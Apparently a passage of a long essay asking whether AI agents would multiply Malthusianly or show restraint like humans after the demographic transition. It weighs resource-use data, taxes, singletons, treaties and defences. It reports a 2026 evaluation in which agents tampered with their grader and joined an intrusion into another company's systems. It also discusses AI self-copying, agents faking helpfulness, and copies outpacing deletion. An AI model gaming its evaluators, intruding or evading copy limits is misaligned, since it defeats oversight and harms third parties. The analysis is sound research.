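In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts but would need to succeed in 20 per cent to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent, so the critical size is about 463 agents. This size depends heavily on how much the agents gain from working together. If each doubling cut the chance of failure by 4.7 per cent, the critical size would be about 86.

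The result rests on several assumptions:

- Agents share their work effectively, so that a bigger group does more useful work.
- Each success adds agents in proportion to the number already there.
- The fraction of agents lost stays the same however large the population becomes.
- Computing resources never become scarce.
- Successful attempts can add agents faster than the population loses them.

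The assumption about losses is doubtful, because a large population would probably attract more attention than a small one. If defenders found a larger fraction of agents as the population grew, they could raise the critical size or stop growth altogether. The assumption about scarcity matters most for a Malthusian return. Without that assumption, growth would slow as unused computers ran out, and resources would eventually limit the population. The model describes how growth could start but not how well off the agents would be when it stopped.

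Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any present population is near a critical size. They point out that OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks stop at groups of 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 on mathematics. They want developers to increase the number of agents gradually and measure how a group's abilities change. If the model is right, people could prevent such a population from growing by keeping it below the critical size, without changing the agents' dispositions.

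### What people have observed so far

Researchers have observed the conditions for selection among AI systems. Models differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread far more widely than others. Researchers have also reported tests in which AI systems copied themselves. Müller and colleagues cite these results as a reason for urgent regulation, but state that this ability did not evolve. Nobody has documented a population of AI systems that maintains its own numbers and evolves outside the laboratory.

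Some behaviour already resembles the faking in Lo and Zhao's model. They describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into another company's computers. This is evidence that agents can turn against the people who evaluate them, but it does not show a growth disposition, because the agents were mainly concerned with their grades, not with making more of their own kind.

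It would be hard to tell when people had lost control of how AI systems reproduce. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to apply until regulators can measure how far a system has moved from one to the other. They propose adding this measurement to existing reviews of AI risk.

Nothing like a demographic transition has yet occurred among AI systems. In the human transition, people who could have raised more children chose not to. Companies retire old models and sometimes run fewer copies, but the owners make those decisions, based on costs and customers. The lack of restraint among present systems is therefore no evidence that AI systems would multiply as much as possible if they could choose. A comparable case would be a lineage that controlled enough resources to make many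 more copies, made only a few, and was not displaced by rivals that made as many as they could.

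## Whether fewer descendants means less use of resources

In Garrett Hardin's pasture, the number of herdsmen never changes. They ruin the land because each of them keeps adding animals, yet the remedy Hardin went on to propose was a limit on births. People who expect rich agents to hold back sometimes make the opposite jump, from the fact that rich people have few children to the hope that rich agents will leave resources unused. Both skip a step, because

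total use = number of agents × use per agent.

Total resource use is the number of agents multiplied by the average use per agent. For small changes the growth rates add, so if a population shrinks by 0.3 per cent a year while use per member grows by 1 per cent a year, total use rises by about 0.7 per cent a year. The demographic transition is evidence about the number of agents, so claims about use per agent need separate evidence.

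### Use per head during and after the transition

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* estimates that the world extracted 30 billion tonnes of crops, timber, fuels, metals and minerals in 1970 and about 107 billion in 2024. The population more than doubled over those years, and use per head rose from 8.4 to 13.2 tonnes. Growing affluence accounted for 40 per cent of the increase in extraction over the past twenty years, and population growth for 27 per cent.

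Most of Brazil's fall in fertility came between 1970 and 2019, when the rate dropped from about five children per woman to about 1.7. Over the same period, its material footprint, which counts the raw materials extracted anywhere in the world for what a country consumes, grew from 7.7 to 18.8 tonnes per head, according to the Brazilian case study in an annex to UNEP's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*. The population also grew, from about 96 million to 210 million, and the total footprint rose from roughly 0.7 to 3.9 billion tonnes. With the same rise per head but no population growth, the total would still have reached 1.8 billion tonnes.

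One of the main explanations of the transition is Hillard Kaplan's argument that parents have fewer children because they spend more on each. If he is right, a family's total spending on children can rise while the number of children falls, so having fewer descendants may not reduce the use of resources.

In countries that finished the transition long ago, resource use per head has stopped rising but remains high. UNEP finds that the material footprint per head of high-income countries has stayed about the same since 2000, at six times that of low-income countries. *Setting a material footprint target in the EU Circular Economy Act* (Oger, 2026) shows that the European Union's footprint peaked at around 18 tonnes per head just before the 2008 financial crisis, fell to about 14 and then levelled off. In 2024 it was 13.7 tonnes per head, or 6.2 billion tonnes in total. The European Environment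 Agency's *Raw material consumption* (2025) gives a slightly higher figure of 14.1 tonnes per head and describes a large further fall in the next decade as unlikely.

More than half of the EU's material footprint is sand, gravel and other non-metallic minerals, mostly for construction. A fall that coincided with a financial crisis therefore probably reflects a drop in construction more than any change in what people want.

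Rich people also use far more than they need. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) estimates Britain's material footprint at 12.6 tonnes per head, more than twice the 5.7 tonnes it estimates would be enough for decent living. Britain's footprint is this large even though the average British woman has perhaps a tenth of the children that biology would allow.

### Japan's numbers

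Japan is the best large test of what depopulation does, because its population has been falling since about 2010. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts its total energy supply at 18.8 exajoules in 2015 and 16.5 in 2025. With population figures added, the identity gives

- 2015: 127 million people × 148 gigajoules each = 18.8 exajoules
- 2025: 123 million people × 134 gigajoules each = 16.5 exajoules

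If each person had kept using 148 gigajoules, the total would have fallen only to 18.2 exajoules. The smaller population therefore accounts for about a quarter of the drop, and lower use per person for the rest. According to JAIF, an association of Japan's nuclear industry, final energy use peaked at the beginning of the 2000s, several years before the population did.

The same calculation for other countries with low fertility gives very mixed results.

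| Change, 2015 to 2025 | Population | Energy per head | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +2% | −24% | −22% |
| Japan | −3% | −9% | −12% |
| Italy | −2% | −9% | −11% |
| South Korea | +1% | +5% | +7% |
| China | +1% | +35% | +37% |

Energy use fell most in Germany, where immigration kept the population growing. It rose in both of the countries with the lowest fertility. China's population began to shrink in 2022, but its energy supply was 14 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2021. Low fertility takes decades to reduce a population, and ten years of industrial growth can easily outweigh the effect.

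These figures count energy where it is burned, which understates the energy use of countries that import many goods. When a German buys a washing machine made in China, the energy used to make it counts towards China's total. Footprints correct for this, and Japan looks less frugal by that measure. Barrahmoune and Matanle (2026), in *Changes in Japan's food consumption footprints under human depopulation*, found that the total footprints of the Japanese food system stayed stable between 2008 and 2022 although the population shrank, and that about 90 per cent of the land and water used to produce that food was abroad. They also report that footprints per head rose by 21 to 30 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a stable total, since the population fell by only about 2.5 per cent. The Japanese case study in UNEP's annex finds that material use has been falling since the 1990s, mainly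 because the country uses less construction material, but that many of the environmental impacts of Japanese consumption have been rising again since about 2014.

Depopulation seems to have reduced demand for water and energy in Japan. Barrahmoune, Matanle and Kim reached this conclusion by modelling the links between the country's population, economy, food, water and energy, though they expect larger benefits to take longer than people have predicted. But electricity demand rose in fiscal 2024 after nearly six years of decline, and Global Transmission's *Japan's energy transition* reports that planners expect it to grow through 2034, although the population will almost certainly keep falling.

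### Forests, cleaner air and concern for nature

The best evidence that rich societies leave more of nature alone comes from land and pollution. Forest area has grown since 1990 in Europe and Asia, and the world's net loss of forest fell from 10.7 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 4.1 million in 2015–2025, according to UN figures in e-mc2.gr's *Deforestation Rate Has Slowed, UN Says, But Not Enough to Meet Targets*. The law now protects about a fifth of the world's forests, according to the Global Landscapes Forum's summary of the UN survey, *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025* (2025). Farms, cities and managed forests took up 1.2 hectares per person in 1970 and 0.63 in 2022, so a population that more than doubled used only 12 per cent more land.

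Japan's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions have also fallen, and were 26.6 per cent lower in fiscal 2024 than in 2013, according to METI's *FY2024 Energy Supply and Demand Report (Revised Report)* (2026). The population fell by about 3 per cent in that time, so population decline explains only about a tenth of the reduction. The Ministry of the Environment's *Japan's National Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Removals in FY 2024* (2026) attributes the latest year's fall in total greenhouse gas emissions to cleaner power and lower factory output.

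Some of the spared land is an effect of trade. Japan produces 38 per cent of its food and 41 per cent of its wood, so it can keep its forests partly because other countries farm and log for it. Land also does not automatically return to nature when people leave. *Biodiversity change under human depopulation in Japan* (Uchida, Matanle and colleagues, 2025) covers 158 sites in farmed, wooded and suburban landscapes, 64 of which were losing population. Urban land grew at 17 of those 64 and shrank at none, while forest expanded at only ten. Most of the species studied kept declining whether the human population rose or fell, partly because many of them live in rice paddies and coppices that farmers had stopped tending.

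Whether people in rich countries care more about nature depends on how researchers ask. *Environmental Attitudes in Cross-National Perspective* (Franzen and Meyer, 2010) found more concern in richer countries, and among richer people within each country. Its surveys asked, among other things, whether people would accept a lower standard of living to protect the environment. *Global Concern for the Environment* (Dunlap and Mertig, 1995), which used a survey of 24 countries, had found less concern in the richer ones on most measures, so concern for nature does not seem to require wealth.

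People's stated concern for the environment is also a poor predictor of their total resource use. In *Good Intents, but Low Impacts*, Moser and Kleinhückelkotten (2018) found that Germans who saw themselves as environmentally minded did more of the things people think of as green, but that income better predicted their overall energy use and carbon footprint. Someone may recycle carefully but also heat a large house and fly twice a year. Concern can still matter through politics, since voters who would never give up flying may support a forest reserve or a limit on power-station emissions. Protected forests are probably the clearest case of rich societies restraining their resource use, because someone could have profited from cutting the trees.

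Much of the rest came from better crops, cleaner power stations and more efficient engines, which let people have the same things with fewer resources and without giving up growth.

### If low fertility lasts for centuries

Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Less Really More?* that population decline will come too late to make much difference to climate change, because fertility takes generations to change the size of a population and emissions per head should be much lower by then. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How do declining fertility and climate change interact?* (2025), adds that fewer people also means slower innovation. Kuruc (2026), one of the same group, calls the direct environmental benefits of a smaller population negligible. According to the Economic Strategy Group's summary (2026), he also argues that a smaller economy must spend a larger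 share of its income on things like carbon capture, whose cost is largely fixed.

Over several centuries, population size would greatly affect resource use. If world fertility settled at 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 29 per cent smaller than the last, and the population would eventually shrink by about 1.1 per cent a year. Material use per head has grown by about 0.9 per cent a year over the past half-century. If it kept growing at that rate, total use would fall by about 0.2 per cent a year. If use per head levelled off everywhere, as it has in high-income countries, total use would fall as fast as the population.

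That is a reason to expect lasting low fertility to spare resources, but the effect depends on how much each person comes to use. *Low Total Fertility in Simple Economic Systems* (2024) models societies in which the population declines while total wealth and wealth per person both rise. The two trends can reinforce each other until the society dies out. In such a society, total resource use could keep rising for a long time as the population fell towards zero.

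### Growth without descendants

An agent can also expand by owning more. A firm that earns 5 per cent a year on its assets and reinvests four fifths of its profit grows by 4 per cent a year, so after a century it is about fifty times its original size but still one agent. A family line that doubled its membership every eighteen years, with constant resource use per member, would increase its total use at about the same rate.

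Selection can also work on ownership. If a single firm began with a thousandth of a country's assets and grew by 3 per cent a year while the rest stayed constant, it would own half of everything after about 234 years, just as the small group in the earlier example became half of the population. The firm would only need to keep its own disposition to grow, without passing it on to anyone.

The agent that reinvests fastest may give up luxuries, like the emulations Hanson expects to win, and so look restrained for a while. Low consumption is therefore a poor sign that an agent will leave resources unused.

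Growth slows in real firms because shareholders take dividends, managers retire, rivals copy good products, and returns usually fall as a firm runs out of profitable things to do. A firm can also own resources without using them up, for example by buying a forest and leaving it standing. An AI system that controlled its own assets would have no shareholders to pay and would not have to retire, so it could keep to one policy for much longer than a firm does. At present, people and companies own the assets that AI systems run on and decide how much to build. The world's data centres used 788 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, by the Energy Institute's count, or about four fifths of what Japan generates in a year. Investment decides how fast that figure grows, and it could double without any growth in population.

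For software, the number of agents is an even poorer guide to resource use. If the computing a mind needs rises in proportion to its speed, one emulation at a thousand times normal speed needs as much computing as a thousand copies at normal speed. The lineage of emulated lawyers that stopped at 16,000 copies instead of 64,000 has running costs of $16 million a month instead of $64 million, but it also has $16 million of profit to spend. If it spends that profit and every dollar buys the same amount of resources, having three quarters fewer copies cuts its resource use by only half. If it invests the profit in other trades, its total use may soon be higher than if it had made all 64,000 copies.

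Reinvestment eventually runs into the same limits as population growth, but the result would not be Malthusian conditions. A few owners would be immensely rich and would use every available resource, leaving nothing for anyone else. The prediction of a Malthusian return can therefore be completely wrong even if no resources are spared.

The demographic transition is good evidence that rich agents may choose to have few successors. It is much weaker evidence that their resource use will stop at any particular level, since use per head levelled off only in the richest countries and far above what people need. It is hardly any evidence that rich agents stop accumulating, and other research on people suggests the opposite. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, found that American households with higher lifetime incomes saved a larger share of them. The United States had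 already finished its transition, and the richer households did not, on average, have more children to leave the money to than the poorer ones.

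## What would make restraint last under each view

Rich people have had small families for about three generations, mostly without being forced to, and their governments have protected some forests that would have been profitable to cut down. Whether such restraint can last depends on what produced it. If wealth and the values that came with it are enough to sustain restraint, societies have to preserve those conditions and carefully choose the goals of any new agents they design. If selection removes people who hold back, good intentions will not be enough, and somebody has to change the rewards so that holding back no longer puts people at a disadvantage.

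### If wealth and values are enough

On this view, nobody has to impose limits on births. Families will stay small as long as schooling raises earnings, women have well-paid work, contraception is easy to get and people admire those who have few children. Money alone does not seem to make people want fewer children, so a society needs to stay rich mainly to support schools, cities and careers. Small families are not enough to spare the environment, because a small population can still consume a great deal. Sparing it also requires either people who at some point stop wanting to consume more, or laws that protect particular forests and rivers from use.

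Wealth might make it easier to agree on such laws. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, reports Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity makes conflict less attractive. Rich neighbours have more to take, but rich people care less about each additional dollar, and Garfinkel thinks the second effect is stronger. Assadi notes that the argument assumes human psychology won't change. If people who never feel they have enough leave more successors, the effect will weaken.

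For agents that people design, lasting restraint depends mainly on choosing the right goals at the start. Assadi thinks advanced AI systems could keep their goals indefinitely, because they need not age or die, error correction can protect their memories, and their owners could reset any system whose goals had drifted. A designer could give them goals that limited resources can fully satisfy, such as keeping one particular forest alive.

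Developers may also have only a few designs to get right. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) argues that if many kinds of highly intelligent agent competed under Malthusian conditions, the ruthless ones would probably win. But training is expensive and developers build on what they already have, so they are likely to try only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. This gives careful designers an opportunity, but only until someone who wants a fast-growing agent can afford to train one.

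Restraint may also look more secure now than it is. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make those countries more competitive. He thinks such disadvantageous choices survive partly because technology changes too fast for selection to favour the practices best suited to any one level of it. If technological change slowed or stopped, selection could have time to do so. Anyone who expects low fertility to last must therefore believe either that society will keep changing or that people's values could withstand a very long period without change.

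### Extinction or a shrinking share

If selection works as Darwin and Hardin expected, a growing minority eventually outnumbers the people who limit their births. Bostrom distinguishes two ways this second group could be outcompeted. They could gradually lose their resources and die out, as usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. Or they could live on, perhaps without their numbers falling, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking.

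Suppose a valley has 1,000 people who keep their numbers constant and 1,000 whose numbers grow by 1 per cent a year. After three centuries the growing group has about 19,800 members, and the restrained group makes up less than 5 per cent of the population. If the restrained group still owns half the valley, each of its members has as much land as at the start, while each member of the growing group has a twentieth of what their ancestors had. But the restrained group has nothing to live on if the growing group has taken its land.

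How much a shrinking share matters depends on why people hold back. A couple who have two children because they prefer that life lose nothing when others have more, as long as nobody takes their home. Someone who holds back to preserve the world's forests loses almost everything they wanted if others cut theirs down, even if their own wood is safe. Bostrom would count a shrinking share as a disaster even if the restrained agents kept all their property. He compares the growing agents to a fire, consuming space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better use.

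For restraint to spare a resource, people must also be able to stop others from using it. A herdsman in Hardin's pasture who keeps fewer animals leaves more grass for his neighbours' animals, so their herds grow and the pasture is no greener.

### Secure property and the rich holdout

Secure property rights are the simplest way to make restraint last, and they could preserve nature even if nearly everyone were poor. The idea comes from the discussion under Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* (2009), a list of ways humanity might avoid living close to subsistence. Dai, a computer scientist, wrote it in response to Robin Hanson's predictions. Hanson replied that he was mostly predicting the median income, because theory makes clearer predictions about medians than about averages.

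Median income can be at subsistence even when a minority is very rich. Suppose one individual receives half of the world's income and everyone else lives at subsistence. The median person is as poor as Hanson predicts, and the average income is only about twice subsistence, yet that one individual could single-handedly preserve much of nature. A Malthusian return therefore need not use up every resource. A few rich owners who refuse to sell could matter more for the environment than the habits of billions.

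Such a holdout is safest once everything has an owner, because growing groups can then expand only by buying or stealing land, and an owner who never sells keeps the same share unless it is stolen. While unclaimed land remains, growing groups will claim it. A holdout who owns half of all claimed land today would own less than 1 per cent after 500 years if other people's claims grew by 1 per cent a year. Bostrom worries about this happening in space, where nobody yet has property rights and the most efficient colonisers would arrive first.

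He also gives reasons to doubt that property rights would protect restrained agents, even on land they already own. More productive agents could rob them openly or influence governments to pass laws that favour the productive. The values of the owners or their heirs could also change. If each heir to a forest has a 95 per cent chance of wanting to keep it, the chance that it survives twenty generations is about 36 per cent, and an heir who fells it cannot undo the decision. Owners who do not die, or a trust with strict rules, would reduce this risk.

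Private owners may also protect too little because each hopes that others will pay. Suppose that saving a forest costs $50 million, and that a million people would each give $100 if their gift alone decided whether it was saved. Together they value the forest at $100 million, twice the cost of saving it. But if each dollar saves a proportional piece of the forest, a $50 gift saves only a millionth of it, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to the giver. So nobody gives, and the forest is lost.

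Owners can be poor even if their property is perfectly secure. *Superintelligence 18* quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book in which he imagines a Malthusian future where most biological humans might be idle and very poor, living on what little their savings or the state gave them. Hanson and Caplan expect humans to consume far more than subsistence. How well owners and their descendants live depends on how much the owners have when wages collapse and how many heirs later share it. If ten people own 1,000 hectares and their family stays the same size, each descendant has 100 hectares. If the family grows by half in every generation, each has 1.7 hectares after ten generations. Where property is secure, families that limit their numbers stay rich, although they become a smaller part of the population.

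### Taxes and subsidies

Governments could instead make restraint pay. Bostrom proposed this to protect what he calls eudaemonic agents, who still care about things like love, art and play, from competitors that give up such things to be more productive. He thinks banning the competitors would be too costly, because they would be very good at many useful jobs. He prefers to tax them and subsidise the eudaemonic agents, so that the competitors do only the work where they bring the greatest benefit. He would leave harmless ones alone, and adds that property-owning robots without feelings could make everybody else richer.

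The same policy could protect agents who limit their growth. Suppose all owners earn 4 per cent a year on their assets. Growers reinvest everything, while restrained owners spend three quarters of their income, for example on keeping land wild, and reinvest the rest. Without a tax, the growers' wealth increases by 4 per cent a year and the restrained owners' by 1 per cent. Taxing the growers' assets and paying the proceeds to the restrained owners can make the two rates equal.

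| Restrained owners' share of all wealth | Yearly tax on growers' assets | Yearly subsidy on restrained owners' assets | Growth of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

A society gives up little to protect a small group but most of its growth to protect a large one. This supports Bostrom's view that those who practice restraint need only some part of the economy in which they can compete.

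But even a policy that slows growth only slightly weakens a society that has rivals. A country that protected 10 per cent of its wealth in this way would grow by 3.7 per cent a year. A neighbour that started at the same size and consisted only of growers would be a third larger after a century and more than twice as large after three. Bostrom concludes that selection would reappear among states, and that the protecting country would become marginal or drop the policy. Its leaders might foresee this and drop the policy long before the country lost anything.

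Bostrom therefore thinks that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could keep such a policy going indefinitely. A singleton has no rivals, so it can safely grow more slowly than its maximum rate. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code so widely shared that people enforced it themselves. It could leave most of life alone and step in only when something threatened its basic rules. He suggests that it could govern distant stars by sending out only colonists who fundamentally want to obey its basic laws, including a law to pass that wish on to all their successors.

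### Limits that leak

Any such rule has to work on nearly everybody because, as Hanson warned, partial limits favour whoever is best at evading them.

In a hypothetical country without a limit on births, most families would grow by 2 per cent a year. One person in a hundred belongs to a group that would grow by only 1 per cent but is very good at hiding children from officials. Without a limit, this group falls to about one person in two thousand after 300 years. If the state stops everyone else from growing, the group makes up one in six people by then and a majority after about 460 years. The limit therefore favours a group whose share would otherwise shrink, and officials have to catch people whose ancestors all escaped earlier inspections.

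Copying would make enforcement even harder. If a lineage of software agents doubles every month and inspectors delete 40 per cent of the copies, it still grows by 20 per cent a month. Inspectors would have to delete half of the copies every month to keep the number from rising. Subsidies can also go to the wrong recipients, since anyone who can pass for a restrained agent can collect the money. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who restore helpful AI systems have the same problem with systems that fake helpfulness.

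One reply in the discussion under Dai's list is more hopeful. Most cells in a human body could keep dividing until they ran out of food, but signals stop them, and the immune system kills most of those that keep dividing anyway. Similarly, a society that added new controls faster than people found ways around them might contain runaway growth indefinitely.

The comparison is imperfect because bodies got their good controls through natural selection. Over a very long time, animals whose cells multiplied too freely left fewer descendants. A singleton would have no rivals or ancestors, so nothing would have tested its controls beforehand. It would have to design them well and notice its own failures.

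### Agreements without a world government

Assadi looks at two alternatives to a world government, strong agreements and strong defences. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is his main historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they won the fights over territory until nearly everyone was a farmer.

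He uses the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work to show that Hardin was wrong to think only the state could save a shared resource. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered places, and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved one place every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They watched one another and needed no outside authority. States have occasionally done the same, as when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

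Larger agreements fail more often because no state can bind itself to keep its word. Assadi discusses treaties under which each country deposits a large sum that it forfeits if it cheats, and robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. Such jointly built machines are hard to trust, though. A 2015 programming contest asked for nuclear warhead inspection software that appeared to work properly but secretly allowed cheating. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, letting a country claim to have dismantled weapons it still had.

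Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) points to another limit of agreements, which is that the competitors in a race don't always all prefer a general slowdown. The emulated lawyers who keep copying themselves until nobody has anything left after running costs do share that preference, since an agreement would make them all better off. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help agents reach such agreements.

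He is more worried about agents that want growth for its own sake, which he called locusts, a name he later regretted. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. Nobody can offer it a better deal, because it doesn't mind the waste. Bostrom's taxes would still restrain such agents if somebody could collect them, but a voluntary treaty would not.

Carlsmith doubts that the strategy-stealing assumption always holds. People who rely on it argue that agents with good aims can copy the locusts' methods, expanding as fast as anyone else and doing what they care about once they are safe. This works for agents who want resources for some later purpose, but it fails for anyone who wants to leave a forest standing, because they would have to cut it down to keep up.

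A group can grow now and limit its numbers later, but its descendants must still want to. If 95 per cent of each generation keeps that intention, only 60 per cent of the tenth generation will have it, and the rest will go on growing.

### Borders that hold

If defence were much easier than attack, restrained groups could ignore their competitors. Assadi's example is the people of the Andaman Islands, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering because for most of history farmers had no ships that could reach them. Dai suggests that nations, or even families, might use such defences to keep out invaders and migrants while limiting their own numbers. They would still have to deal with people inside the border who wanted large families.

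Hanson answered that a few safe countries would not raise the median income of the whole world. That is true, but it matters less to people who only want their own society to keep its way of life. Another reply in the same discussion pointed out that the median would rise if most nations limited their populations. Strong defences would make such limits more likely, because each nation could adopt them without waiting for everyone to agree.

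Whether defence will be easier than attack is very uncertain. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimates a chance of about 80 per cent that defence will be easier in space, because places there are far apart and whoever arrives first could defend them with a small part of their resources. On that estimate, ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. But the commenter accepts that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, and Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about a kind of war that has never been fought.

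Assadi combines world government, strong agreements and strong defences into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who puts the chances that the three safeguards never arise at 70, 70 and 50 per cent, each given that the earlier ones have not arisen, should think an evolutionary future at least 24 per cent likely. Getting below 1 per cent takes much more confidence in the safeguards, such as an 80 per cent chance that each arises if the earlier ones have not. The result is a minimum because a world government might exist and still not stop the competition.

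The formula assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, and people who expect the demographic transition to last reject this assumption. Small families spread without a world government, a treaty or a fortress. If people go on wanting few children for reasons that selection cannot remove, the probability of an evolutionary future could be far lower than Assadi's minimum. The objection is much stronger for births than for the use of resources, because one determined user can empty a common pool.

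### Routes that need no restraint

Dai's other scenarios would keep people above subsistence without anyone having to hold back on principle. In one, growth never ends, which may be possible because we do not fully understand physics or what makes things valuable. Hanson had once written that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. He replied to Dai that he could not prove a limit but could estimate one from the best physics available.

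Restraint might also last because powerful nations need machines as well as people. A nation that spent too much on raising children and too little on machines would fall behind, so it would have to limit births. Dai believes this was why China adopted its one-child policy. Hanson told him to learn more growth theory. Even if Dai is right, this pressure would limit the number of humans but not the use of resources, and it would not limit agents that are themselves machines.

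Dai also suggests that ideas might keep drawing people's time and money away from raising children. Genes that make people resist such ideas would spread, but new ideas would keep appearing, much as new ways of life do in the model by Kolk and colleagues. Hanson objected that having children can be a good way to spread ideas. His objection fits the Amish and the Haredim, who pass on their beliefs mainly by raising large families in them.

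In Dai's last scenario, disease, war or natural disasters regularly reduce the population. Survivors might then live well, as English labourers did after the Black Death. But as one reply noted, this keeps the worst part of what Malthus described, because many people would die before they could have children.

### Whether the safeguards are worth their dangers

A world government strong enough to enforce restraint could also enforce anything else, and Bostrom accepts that an oppressive one might become global and permanent. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide tyranny would be unusually stable, because its rulers would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A world government might also fail to enforce restraint for long enough. Assadi notes that even one lasting a million years would cover only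 a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life.

Carlsmith compares rulers who suppress possible competitors with Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. He argues that agents that lived only to expand would still have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would be intelligent, perhaps conscious, and perhaps as varied as nature is now. But he thinks an unrestrained future could well be terrible, and that the best futures would need some limits on competition despite their dangers.

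Some people who expect selection to prevail don't want to stop it. In *Earth: A Status Report*, Hanson writes that he accepts that his descendants will go on competing and that evolution will change their values where necessary. Assadi doesn't go that far, but he warns that if competition determines history, efforts to resist it may achieve little. He thinks agreements between states may be a more promising goal than a world government.

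A small high-fertility group would take centuries to become the majority, so a society could watch it for generations before deciding whether to limit births. A lineage of copied agents might become the majority in less than a year, so rules on copying would have to exist before anyone knew whether the agents would limit their own copying, and the rules might prove unnecessary.
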